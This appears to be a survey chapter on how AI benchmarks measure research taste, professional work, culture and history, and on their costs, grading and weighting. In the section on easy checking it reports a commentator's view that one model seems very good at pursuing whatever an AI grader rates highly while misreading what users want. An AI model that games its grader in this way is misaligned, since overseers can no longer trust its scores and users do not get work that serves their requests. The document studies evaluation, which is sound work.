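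*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among the preferences that researchers felt strongly about. The team then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%.

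The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of 50%, as they could easily have done by guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, though both were among the best models at general agent tasks. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

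Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs were part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

The 77% standard is itself uncertain. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers make mistakes independently, then 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87% on this test. Experienced researchers could also share mistaken preferences, in which case a better judge would lose marks for disagreeing with them. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The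 reader objected that the models also had too few resources, with no web search and very little text in which to think.

Models do much better when researchers can measure the outcome, even at what people in the field call research taste. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by 24 human experts, at least two of whom worked on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best expert score with less than half the computing, a 2.3-fold advantage, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

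The apparent speed of progress on TasteVal depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, however, have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. People could therefore use the same experiment to support or dispute a claim of a breakthrough.

Two other studies separate choosing a research question from answering it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals resembled the published work in broad direction,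 but much less in concrete approach. A model could score poorly on this test by proposing a good idea that no researcher had published, so the test measures resemblance to human researchers better than it measures quality.

### Does easy checking explain the pattern?

Subjects that engineers know well usually have answers that somebody can check, but TASTE and the diagnosis study separate the two. In TASTE, models did badly at judging AI safety research, their builders' own field, but Microsoft's system did well at medical diagnosis. We would expect the opposite if models were simply good at whatever engineers know and care about. The results fit better with the idea that models are good at tasks whose answers somebody can check, whatever the subject, because companies can train on such tasks.

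Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's assessment, based partly on other users' reactions, but it is what we would expect if training rewarded passing a check more reliably than it rewarded understanding the request.

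Easy checking doesn't explain everything. A program can check whether an agent has changed the right setting on a computer, yet in METR's early comparison models were far worse at using computers than at writing software. Chess puzzles are even easier to check, but models have made only halting progress on them. Checking makes training possible, but a company still has to decide that the skill is worth training, and some tasks may be harder for models in other ways. Models also do well at designing political science studies, even though no program can mark a study design as right or wrong. Perhaps they learned this from textbooks, which contain a great deal about how to design a study and much less about which questions are worth asking.

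Low scores on hard-to-check tasks are also harder to interpret. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is the model's mistake unless the answer key is faulty. But when a model disagrees with researchers who often disagree with each other, the researchers may sometimes be the ones who are wrong. Better judges and more pairs would help separate the model's errors from the researchers'. TASTE has only 92 pairs and a margin of error of ten points, so it can't show whether one leading model has better judgement than another.

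If having a checkable answer matters more than subject, a coding score may predict a model's performance on medical cases with known answers better than it predicts the model's judgement about what software to build. Adding questions from new professions would then broaden a test suite less than it appears to, if the only questions added were those that already have an answer key.

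## How can tests be made to cover more kinds of work and more people?

Most kinds of work have no answer key. To test a model on insurance claims or staff rotas, people have to supply realistic tasks and judge the results, which costs far more than reusing a mathematics contest. Since 2025 several groups have paid for such tests, taking tasks from lists of occupations, freelancers' old files, hired professionals, companies that already use agents, and members of the public. The source of the tasks largely determines which work a test still misses.

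### Sampling from occupations

OpenAI used economic statistics to choose the occupations in *GDPval*, its test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 chosen occupations include film editors, social workers and concierges, and together earn $3 trillion a year.

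People who do these jobs wrote the tasks. They had 14 years' experience on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the expert's own finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet, following World Health Organization standards that the model has to find on the web. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, so doing every task once would take over 9,000 hours. Each task was also reviewed five times on average, which took additional time.

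Grading also takes a lot of expert time. Experts from the same occupation compare pieces of work without being told who or what produced them, and each comparison takes over an hour. For the launch results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every published task and had three people grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a grading model that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute.

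The graders could sometimes guess which model had done the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Formatting may also have swayed them. Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides than on plain text, and The Decoder suggests that neat formatting won points even where the content was weaker. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check the layout and accuracy of its work. Part of that gain is legitimate, because GPT-5 had been leaving black squares in over half of its PDFs, which no client would accept.

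When GDPval launched, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for its later model GPT-6 Astra. A win rate does not show how bad the losing work was. Few hospitals would want an assistant that does better than the expert on three tasks out of four but makes a dangerous mistake on the fourth.

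Adding occupations is possible but slow. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks from the data company Snorkel AI. It adds 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as purchasing managers and environmental scientists, bringing the combined total to 80. The new tasks take a median of four hours, compared with 2.34 for the published GDPval tasks, and come with a median of six files instead of one. But 83 tasks allow little more than two for each new occupation, far too few to score a model's performance in the occupations now covered.

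### Buying finished work

A test maker can collect jobs that clients have already paid for instead of commissioning new tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI did this for the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). According to the benchmark's web page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the work. The organisers began with 550 projects and kept 240, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work that the freelancer delivered. Examples include animating a set of earbuds and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though the median cost was $200.

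The tasks were cheap, because freelancers received an average of $41 for handing over an old project. Judging the results is expensive, because three trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when AI systems fail nearly every project. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), mostly by rejecting the same work.

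Using real projects does not guarantee a representative sample. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical work and projects that involve talking to the client or take months to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Reviewers must also be able to judge the result by looking or listening, and Brand and Burnham say this is why the index leans towards design, video and other multimedia. So ease of marking still influences the choice of work, although here a person inspects a file, while in most benchmarks a program checks an answer.

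The best score at launch was 2.5%. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Some of the rise up to July came from giving the models more time and support. The original tests had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. By July each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. These changes don't explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and still scored under 4%.

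The organisers also tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge. They adjusted it until it gave earlier models about the right score, roughly 3%, then used it on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the judge accepted too many. Asked to redesign a bathroom, the model delivered an attractive AI-generated picture and a crude, untextured 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed the problem, but today's agents are poor at operating that kind of software, and so are the AI judges built from them. An AI grader that agrees with experts about older models, as OpenAI's does on GDPval, may therefore be inaccurate on newer ones.

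METR measures models by the length of task they can complete, but in the Remote Labor Index a model's success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours. Anyone who wants to know how models do at a new kind of work probably has to test it, since the time it takes people is a poor guide.

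### Rubrics written by professionals

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, has its experts write both the tasks and the rubrics for marking them. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Mercor's APEX benchmark with 400 cases, 100 each for investment banking associates, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. The company drew 137 experts from its own platform. For each case, an expert wrote a request, supplied source documents and drew up a rubric of about 15 pass-or-fail criteria.

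In one published case, a model must calculate the returns on buying a distributor of heating and cooling equipment under two exit plans. The rubric has ten criteria, five for each plan. For the first, the correct answer is a net return to investors of 29.79%, and anything from 29.49% to 30.09% counts. Because the criteria are small factual statements, a language model can do the marking, so testing another model takes no further expert time. But a score of 50% could mean that the model met every criterion for one plan and none for the other, or that it made mistakes in both. The rubric also does not cover whether the purchase was a good idea, which an adviser would want to know.

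GPT-5 had the highest score in November 2025, meeting 67.0% of the criteria on average. The best score for each job ranged from 63.0% in investment banking to 77.9% in law. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked all the answers, including its own, but such specific criteria leave less room for favouritism than a judgement of overall quality would.

Mercor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to experts like the ones who wrote APEX, and developers who learn that their models do poorly at banking or law may buy more of their time. Scale AI and Snorkel AI sell training data, so all three companies have a reason to choose tasks that models fail, though this doesn't make their scores wrong. The makers of APEX-Agents, Mercor's later test of agents in similar professions, used language models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less like ordinary work this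 had made the tasks.

OpenAI used the same method on a much larger scale for health in *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), working with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 rubric criteria. Answers gain or lose points under these criteria, which cover accuracy, communication and whether the answer asks for missing information. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and on a sample of criteria it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. At launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. Most of the conversations are synthetic and don't involve real patients.

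### Tasks from companies that use agents

Professionals who write benchmark tasks tend to state clearly what they want, which colleagues and clients often fail to do. *AlphaEval* by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tries to preserve the vagueness of real requests. The team asked seven companies that use AI agents in their main business what they needed, then turned those needs into 94 tasks in six occupational domains, revising the tasks with the companies. Depending on the task, grading may combine a rubric, a reference answer, a language model's verdict and automated tests of a program's interface.

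AlphaEval tests whole products, since that is what companies buy. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so changing the software around the model lowered the score by 11 points. Scores also varied by domain, from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources.

The 94 tasks average only about 16 per domain. The companies are also unusual in having already found an agent useful enough to build a business on, so the test is unlikely to include work that agents cannot yet do at all. A survey of 27 AI companies by Lu and colleagues suggests why tests like this are scarce. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their agents, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task.

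An organisation can also build a test from its own work, as Epoch AI did. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of that test, in which the jobs included graphic design and planning research projects. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Such a test is probably more useful than any public ranking to an employer deciding whether to delegate its own work to AI, though the results are little guide to anyone else's work.

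### Secret tests and public ones

WorkBench, a test of office work, shows that a broader test can be cheap if a program can check the results. It simulates a small company's calendar, inbox, website statistics, customer records and project board. Each of its 690 tasks gives an agent a request, such as moving a meeting, and a program compares the final state of the records with the correct one. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that running Claude Fable 5 costs 35.5 cents a task, or about $245 for the whole test. By comparison, expert grading of one model on GDPval takes around 2,000 hours.

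The best agent completed 43% of the tasks in 2024, and Fable 5 completed 98% in June 2026. Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. But the tasks and answers have been on the internet since 2024, and Styles and Miller say they cannot tell real improvement from memorisation. They also had to correct errors in the test. One task required a meeting that broke the test's rule about working hours, so a model that correctly refused was marked wrong. The corrections alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%.

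The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private, and Mercor keeps its 400 APEX cases private too. But outsiders must then trust the makers about what the test contains. Brand and Burnham, for example, had only ten public projects to help them judge how realistic the index was. Publication can also spoil a test in other ways. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the web, and about 5% are written as if an event that has since happened were still in the future. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier in hindsight.

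### Other languages and other authors

A test that covered every occupation in the United States could still miss most of the world's people. IndQA, which OpenAI published in November 2025, has 2,278 questions in 12 languages spoken in India, on subjects such as food, law, religion and everyday life. OpenAI recruited 261 specialists to write the questions in their own languages, along with rubrics and ideal answers. MMMLU, by contrast, translates an English exam, so it keeps that exam's questions about subjects such as American history. GPT-5 had the best IndQA score at launch, about 35%. The low score is partly a result of OpenAI keeping only questions that most of its own leading models failed, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly for a similar reason. India was also ChatGPT's second-largest market, so commercial interest can broaden tests as well as narrow them.

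The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, lets people outside AI companies choose what models are tested on. On its website, Weval, anyone can write prompts and describe in plain language what a good answer should include or avoid. The site sends the prompts to many models and has language models score the answers against the description. A tenants' association, for example, could test whether models give the correct notice period for eviction in its city.

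Letting anyone contribute tests creates problems of quality and reach. A volunteer may get the law wrong, and a set of ten prompts gives a very noisy score. Contributors are limited to people with the time, confidence and internet access. A language model that marks answers in a language it handles poorly may also miss the errors that worried the test's author.

### Three principles, applied to GDPval

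Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks to occupations and then proposed three principles for designing new benchmarks. A benchmark should cover many domains and skills, or focus on neglected ones that people already use computers for, such as management and law. Its tasks should be realistic and as complex as the work they represent. Its scoring should show how an agent did at each stage, not only whether the final result was right.

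GDPval has the best coverage of any benchmark in the study. Its published tasks reach nearly half of the job families and more skills than any other benchmark's. Its gaps come from OpenAI's rules, which exclude physical work, proprietary software, private personal data and communication between people. Excluding communication leaves out a large part of what managers do.

The tasks are only partly realistic. Experienced professionals based them on their own work, and Wang and colleagues found that such tasks combine more domains and skills than automatically generated ones. But each request includes everything the model needs to know, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, models did worse. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would lead people to delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the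 results, as programmers now do, but would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

GDPval does worst on step-by-step grading. To produce the medical equipment quote, a model has to find the right standards, choose products that meet them, look up the prices, add them up and lay out the spreadsheet. A model that gets only the product choice wrong loses the comparison, just like a model that gets everything wrong. Separate marks for each step would show the manufacturer which parts it could safely delegate. Writing these checkpoints by hand is expensive, so Wang and colleagues suggest recording people as they do the task and deriving the steps from the recording. But a model that finds a better method could then lose marks for not working like a person. WorkBench avoids this by checking only the final state, so it cannot show where an agent went wrong.

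### Measuring what happens to users

Reiter, who studies how AI can support patients, wants test suites to drop overlapping mathematics tests and measure more of what users care about. He also wants researchers to rely less on scores and more on human evaluation and measures of real-world impact. In his own work, language models have repeatedly produced text that upset patients or was otherwise inappropriate. He says he has tried and failed to get support for a benchmark that measures this. He calls the reasoning circular, because people treat emotional sensitivity as unimportant when no benchmark measures it, and then see no reason to build one.

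He proposes impact measurement only briefly, but a reader of his blog gives a good example. In a 2025 study, clinicians used an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from consultations. The outcome that matters is whether clinicians spend less time on paperwork. A benchmark of note-writing cannot measure that, because even excellent notes might take so long to check that nobody saves any time.

A controlled trial would give half the clinicians the scribe and compare the two groups. If the time clinicians spend on notes each day has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the hospital wants to detect a saving of five minutes with the usual error rates, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² clinicians, or about 250. Recruiting 500 clinicians takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results are in. Patwardhan and colleagues make a related argument for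 testing abilities directly. They say that electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, so measures of adoption and growth lag far behind what a technology can do.

Researchers can also look for effects across a whole market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from Upwork too, but nobody could have predicted those budgets from its scores. Governments can use market data to see whether AI is changing work, although it is hard to separate AI's effect from other changes. It is also hard to identify which model was responsible, so the data won't help a buyer choose between two models. Trials and market studies are therefore better as a check on benchmarks than as a replacement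 for them.

### Who decides how much each task counts?

A broad test suite still needs weights, and these can determine which model ranks first, as in the invented example of two models. There are at least four reasonable ways to set the weights.

| Weight tasks by | Favours | Slights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | Office support, retail, care | Small professions, unpaid work |
| Total wages | Management, software, law | Low-paid work such as care, unpaid work |
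| Present use of AI | Programming, drafting and editing | Work that AI does badly, people who don't use it |
| Unmet need | Patients, benefit claimants, speakers of neglected languages | Work whose users are already well served |

Weighting a test by number of workers treats an hour of anyone's job as equally important, while weighting it by wages values that hour at what an employer pays for it. Wages are a sensible measure for an investor who wants to know how much money AI could save. But if a manager earns $120,000 a year and a care worker $35,000, the care worker's job counts for less than a third as much. Neither method counts people who look after a disabled child or an elderly parent at home without pay, although they may need more help than the manager does. Pay also reflects bargaining power and custom, so weighting a test by wages lets these influence AI developers' priorities.

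Tests based on how people use chatbots now cover unpaid activities, since people ask about benefit claims and recipes as well as their jobs. But these tests favor tasks that developers have already made work. Basing tests on unmet need corrects for this. Unmet need is the hardest to measure, though, because no database lists the questions people would ask if they trusted the answers. Someone also has to decide whose needs come first, which is a company in the case of IndQA and whoever chooses to contribute in the case of Weval.

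In SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against trying to represent the whole economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can use the best models very profitably, and they call it a mistake to build a general test from GDP shares or lists of occupations. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 14 specialised partners and covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading, software engineering and AI self-improvement. The best model scores 12%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance, although government and real estate are two of GDPval's nine sectors.

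About two-thirds of those fields are engineering or computing, so choosing fields by forecast revenue selects much the same subjects that builders have always tested. This is not anchoring, because Kan and colleagues say what they left out and why. Investors who share their forecast have good reason to use the benchmark. The word "general" in its subtitle, "The General Agentic Benchmark", could mislead a housing department, which has no such reason.

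Test makers often decide how much each kind of work counts without saying so. GDPval uses wages to select occupations but includes the same number of tasks from each, so a concierge's work counts as much as a software developer's. The Remote Labor Index reports both the share of projects a model completes and the dollars it would have earned. A $2,000 project counts the same as a $200 project in the first figure and ten times as much in the second. Publishing a separate score for each kind of work, with its margin of error, would let readers apply their own weights. That requires enough tasks in each field, and GDPval's five public tasks per occupation are still too few to show a social worker much about how well models do social work.

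## How can tests cover writing, history and culture, where experts disagree?

Cohen (2025), in *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, describes sitting the history part of Humanity's Last Exam. He has a doctorate in history but got only one answer right, on a multiple-choice question. The exam had 16 history questions, four of them about naval battles, and over 1,200 mathematics questions. Adding history questions would fix the imbalance but would not meet his main objection. He thinks advanced work in his field depends less on correct answers than on unusual questions. For example, James Johnson's book *Listening in Paris* began with the question of why once-rowdy concert audiences became silent. An exam that supplies the questions can't show whether a model would have thought to ask that.

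A year later, Cohen reported in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* (2026) that the latest models were roughly three times as good at the exam, but he still thought chatbots were mostly "answer-machines". His new example is Benoît Mandelbrot's 1967 study "How Long Is the Coast of Britain?". The answer can't simply be looked up, because it depends on the length of the ruler: a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets. Thinking about this led Mandelbrot to fractal geometry. Cohen doubts that a model trained on everything published before the study would have been curious about the coast. He is more hopeful about tools that help people find questions, such as a library search that reports what nobody has studied.

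Experts can grade research ideas, at least roughly. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from AI systems without knowing which system had produced each one. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. So it is possible to test how well models ask questions, but the test would reward ideas that look good to experts at first sight, and a panel that saw only Mandelbrot's title might have given it a low mark.

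### AI as a cultural technology

In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) object to the way benchmarks treat culture. They call generative AI a cultural technology because it learns from what people have written and made, and people then use it to write and make more. Benchmarks usually assume that a task has one right solution, but writing a letter or painting a portrait has no single right solution, and a score can fail to capture why people do it. Kommers and colleagues turn to hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret texts and other works and how they can tell a good interpretation from a bad one.

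They describe three problems that a test of cultural work has to deal with:

- *Situatedness* means that meaning depends on context. *Huckleberry Finn* reads differently today from how it read in nineteenth-century America. Chatbots tend to hide this by answering as if from no particular point of view.
- *Plurality* means that several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities differ in their values and in which sources they trust.
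- *Ambiguity* means that readings of the same work naturally conflict, and that settling the conflict can do harm. A poem loses much of its richness if it allows only one reading.

Their three principles for benchmarks respond to these problems. Testers should evaluate a model repeatedly over several exchanges instead of scoring one answer to one prompt. They should include people and look at what a person and a model produce together. They should also measure the cultural context, so that a result shows whom an answer suited and for what purpose.

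The article reports no test of its own, though it cites partial examples, such as a benchmark of cultural expectations with over 10,000 human annotations. It argues that nobody can build a comprehensive suite of cultural tasks because cultural work means too many things in different settings. This is probably true, but it is also true of office work, and a sample of office tasks can still be useful.

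### Testing a summary of a contested source

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about the years 1831 to 1930, sets two accounts of Western education in India side by side. In 1882 the colonial government's education commission wrote that Thomas Macaulay's advocacy had "turned the scale against the Orientalists", the officials who preferred to support learning in Sanskrit, Arabic and Persian. In 1922 Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, credited Indians themselves and pointed out that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education.

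If a tester asks a model to summarise the commission's passage, a conventional benchmark might compare the result with a single reference summary, such as "Macaulay won the argument for English education in India." A model that wrote exactly this would get full marks, even though a pupil who read it would learn the colonial government's account of its own history as plain fact.

A test that followed the three principles could go like this:

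1. The tester names a reader and a purpose, such as a 16-year-old in Kolkata preparing for a history lesson. Later the tester repeats the task for a different reader, such as a researcher studying colonial administration.
2. Historians check the model's summary for plain mistakes, such as a wrong date or the wrong author.
3. Each historian judges separately whether the summary makes clear whose view it reports and whether it mentions that others disagree. They also check how it handles an ambiguity. The passage could mean that Macaulay brought Western education to India, which Basu's evidence contradicts, or only that he changed government policy, which it does not.
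4. The tester shows the model Basu's account and asks for a revision. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) suggests looking at which claims change in response to an expert's evidence. A model that ignored Basu would do badly, and so would one that dropped the commission's view altogether.
5. Several pupils read the final version, then say who wrote the source and what historians dispute about it.

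The tester might find that the model identifies the commission when it writes for researchers but leaves it out when it writes for pupils. A teacher could act on that finding, but the tester would need many more sources before generalizing about the model.

Checking for plain mistakes matters because some disagreements are errors. The literary essay *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* argues that models have wrongly learned from the internet that art is all interpretation, when many people are wrong about the literal meaning of "The Road Not Taken". *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) makes a similar point about scholarship, which already requires sources, citations and replies to counterexamples. It adds that a new document can change the question, which is a good reason to evaluate in more than one round.

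### Literary questions with answers

Some questions about literature have answers that experts can write down. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) collects 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, each with an ideal answer. One asks how a speech by Othello shows his jealousy of Desdemona. The right response is that it doesn't, because at that point he suspects nothing. In another, someone promises a long backstory and hears the reply "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the story" or "leave it out", and an answer must give both readings to get full marks. An answer key can therefore include an ambiguity, as long as the experts agree it exists.

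Human graders gave Claude Fable 5 the highest score, 72.3%. The average for literary analysis across all 17 models was 35.1%, but that includes several small models and two not trained as assistants. One question presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, and every model got zero for its account of how the new style changed the speech.

Foster and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the models' answers to reworded questions. Sol and the human graders agreed on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs. They agreed less on single questions, where their scores differed by at least one point out of two about a fifth of the time, though differences between the answers may explain some of this. A smaller grader, Qwen3 14B, gave full marks to a joke explanation that relied on a vinyl record nobody had mentioned. A strong model grader thus seems reliable enough to compare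 models over a whole test, but not to grade a single student essay.

### Who decides what good writing is?

Readers disagree more about whether a piece of writing is good than about what it means. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same. Then 28 readers trained in those programmes and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. Before a second round, the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works.

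| Judgements of writing quality | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI excerpt, ordinary prompting | about 27% | about 57% |
| Chose the AI excerpt, after training on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement within the group, ordinary prompting | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement within the group, after training on the author | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The first row converts the study's odds ratios into percentages. On the agreement scale, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With ordinary prompting, a publisher who asked only trained readers would have concluded that people write better than AI, and one who asked only general readers would have concluded the opposite. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own, but a shared idea of good prose may have influenced them at first. If so, their later preference for the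 AI excerpts is more surprising. The models in the study date from 2024.

A panel can produce reliable scores even when its members agree little with one another. If any two readers' scores correlate at only 0.2, the average scores of two panels of ten would correlate at about 0.71, which is 10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), and those of two panels of fifty at about 0.93. Averaging over many questions helps in a similar way. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a creative-writing test on which experts agree only moderately about single items but strongly about the total. But averaging removes only random differences. If trained and general readers want different things from a story, larger panels will measure that difference more precisely without removing it.

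Model graders introduce biases of their own. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 stories from an online writing forum with 100 stories by five AI models. Human readers gave the two sets almost the same marks for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. An open-source model gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every AI story a 5, so its marks could not show which of the five models wrote best. On the human stories, the rank correlation between its marks and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. This was only one grader, and a stronger one might do better.

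However, cheap human graders can be worse than cheap models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared expert ratings of summaries with ratings from crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. Their agreement on coherence was 0.02, very close to chance. Two model graders matched the experts better than the crowd workers did on three of four criteria. Graders can check whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with its source, but they have no such reference for judging whether a story is surprising.

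### History exams at 96% and under 30%

Early history tests for language models mostly asked for facts. One such test, HiST-LLM, draws on 36,000 data points about more than 600 past societies, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven older models scored between 33.6% and 46% on HiST-LLM's multiple-choice questions.

Models' scores vary widely across newer exams with written answers. For *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exam in history. The best two scored about 96%, while pupils averaged 44.1%. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected imperial China's civil servants. With a standard prompt, none of the 18 models reached 30% on the main tasks.

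Much of the gap probably comes from how the answers are marked. Gao's historians wrote 10,891 criteria, or about 27 per question, so an answer can be correct and still miss most of the points. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning, but were much worse at defining terms and stating facts than historians who had access to books. A score under 30% therefore doesn't mean a model reasons much worse than a historian.

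The Polish exam was too generous to essays that argued the wrong side. Some topics required pupils to argue against a given thesis. GPT-5.4 failed to do this in two-thirds of its attempts, but those essays averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, compared with 14.69 for essays on the right side. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay marks reflect fluency more than historical thinking. Some short questions exposed mistakes better. When models had to put sources in chronological order, several relied on the content of the texts and ignored who had written them and when.

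Gao and colleagues directly tested whether models could bring together historians' different viewpoints, and this was the models' weakest skill. The best model met only 23% of the criteria for it. But these were just 97 of the 10,891 criteria, and the team had discarded questions so contested that the historians could not define stable criteria. This made the marking more reliable but left out some of the questions on which historians disagree most.

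### Folktales, haiku and new categories

Scholars in cultural analytics use computers to study culture through large collections, and much of their work is sorting texts into categories. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten such tasks in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*. Given a description and ten examples, GPT-4o sorted folktales into 70 standard types with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% for the best program trained specifically for the task.

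GPT-4o did much worse with "technological strangeness", a category researchers had recently invented for sentences that introduce a new technology in science fiction. It got 56% right, no better than giving the most common answer every time, while trained programs reached 88%. Models were generally strong on well-known categories and weak on new ones. This matters for research because new categories are often the reason for doing a study.

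These results are two years old. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) says that scholars now need little or no special training data for many tasks. But progress is uneven. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and found that the models struggled to annotate them.

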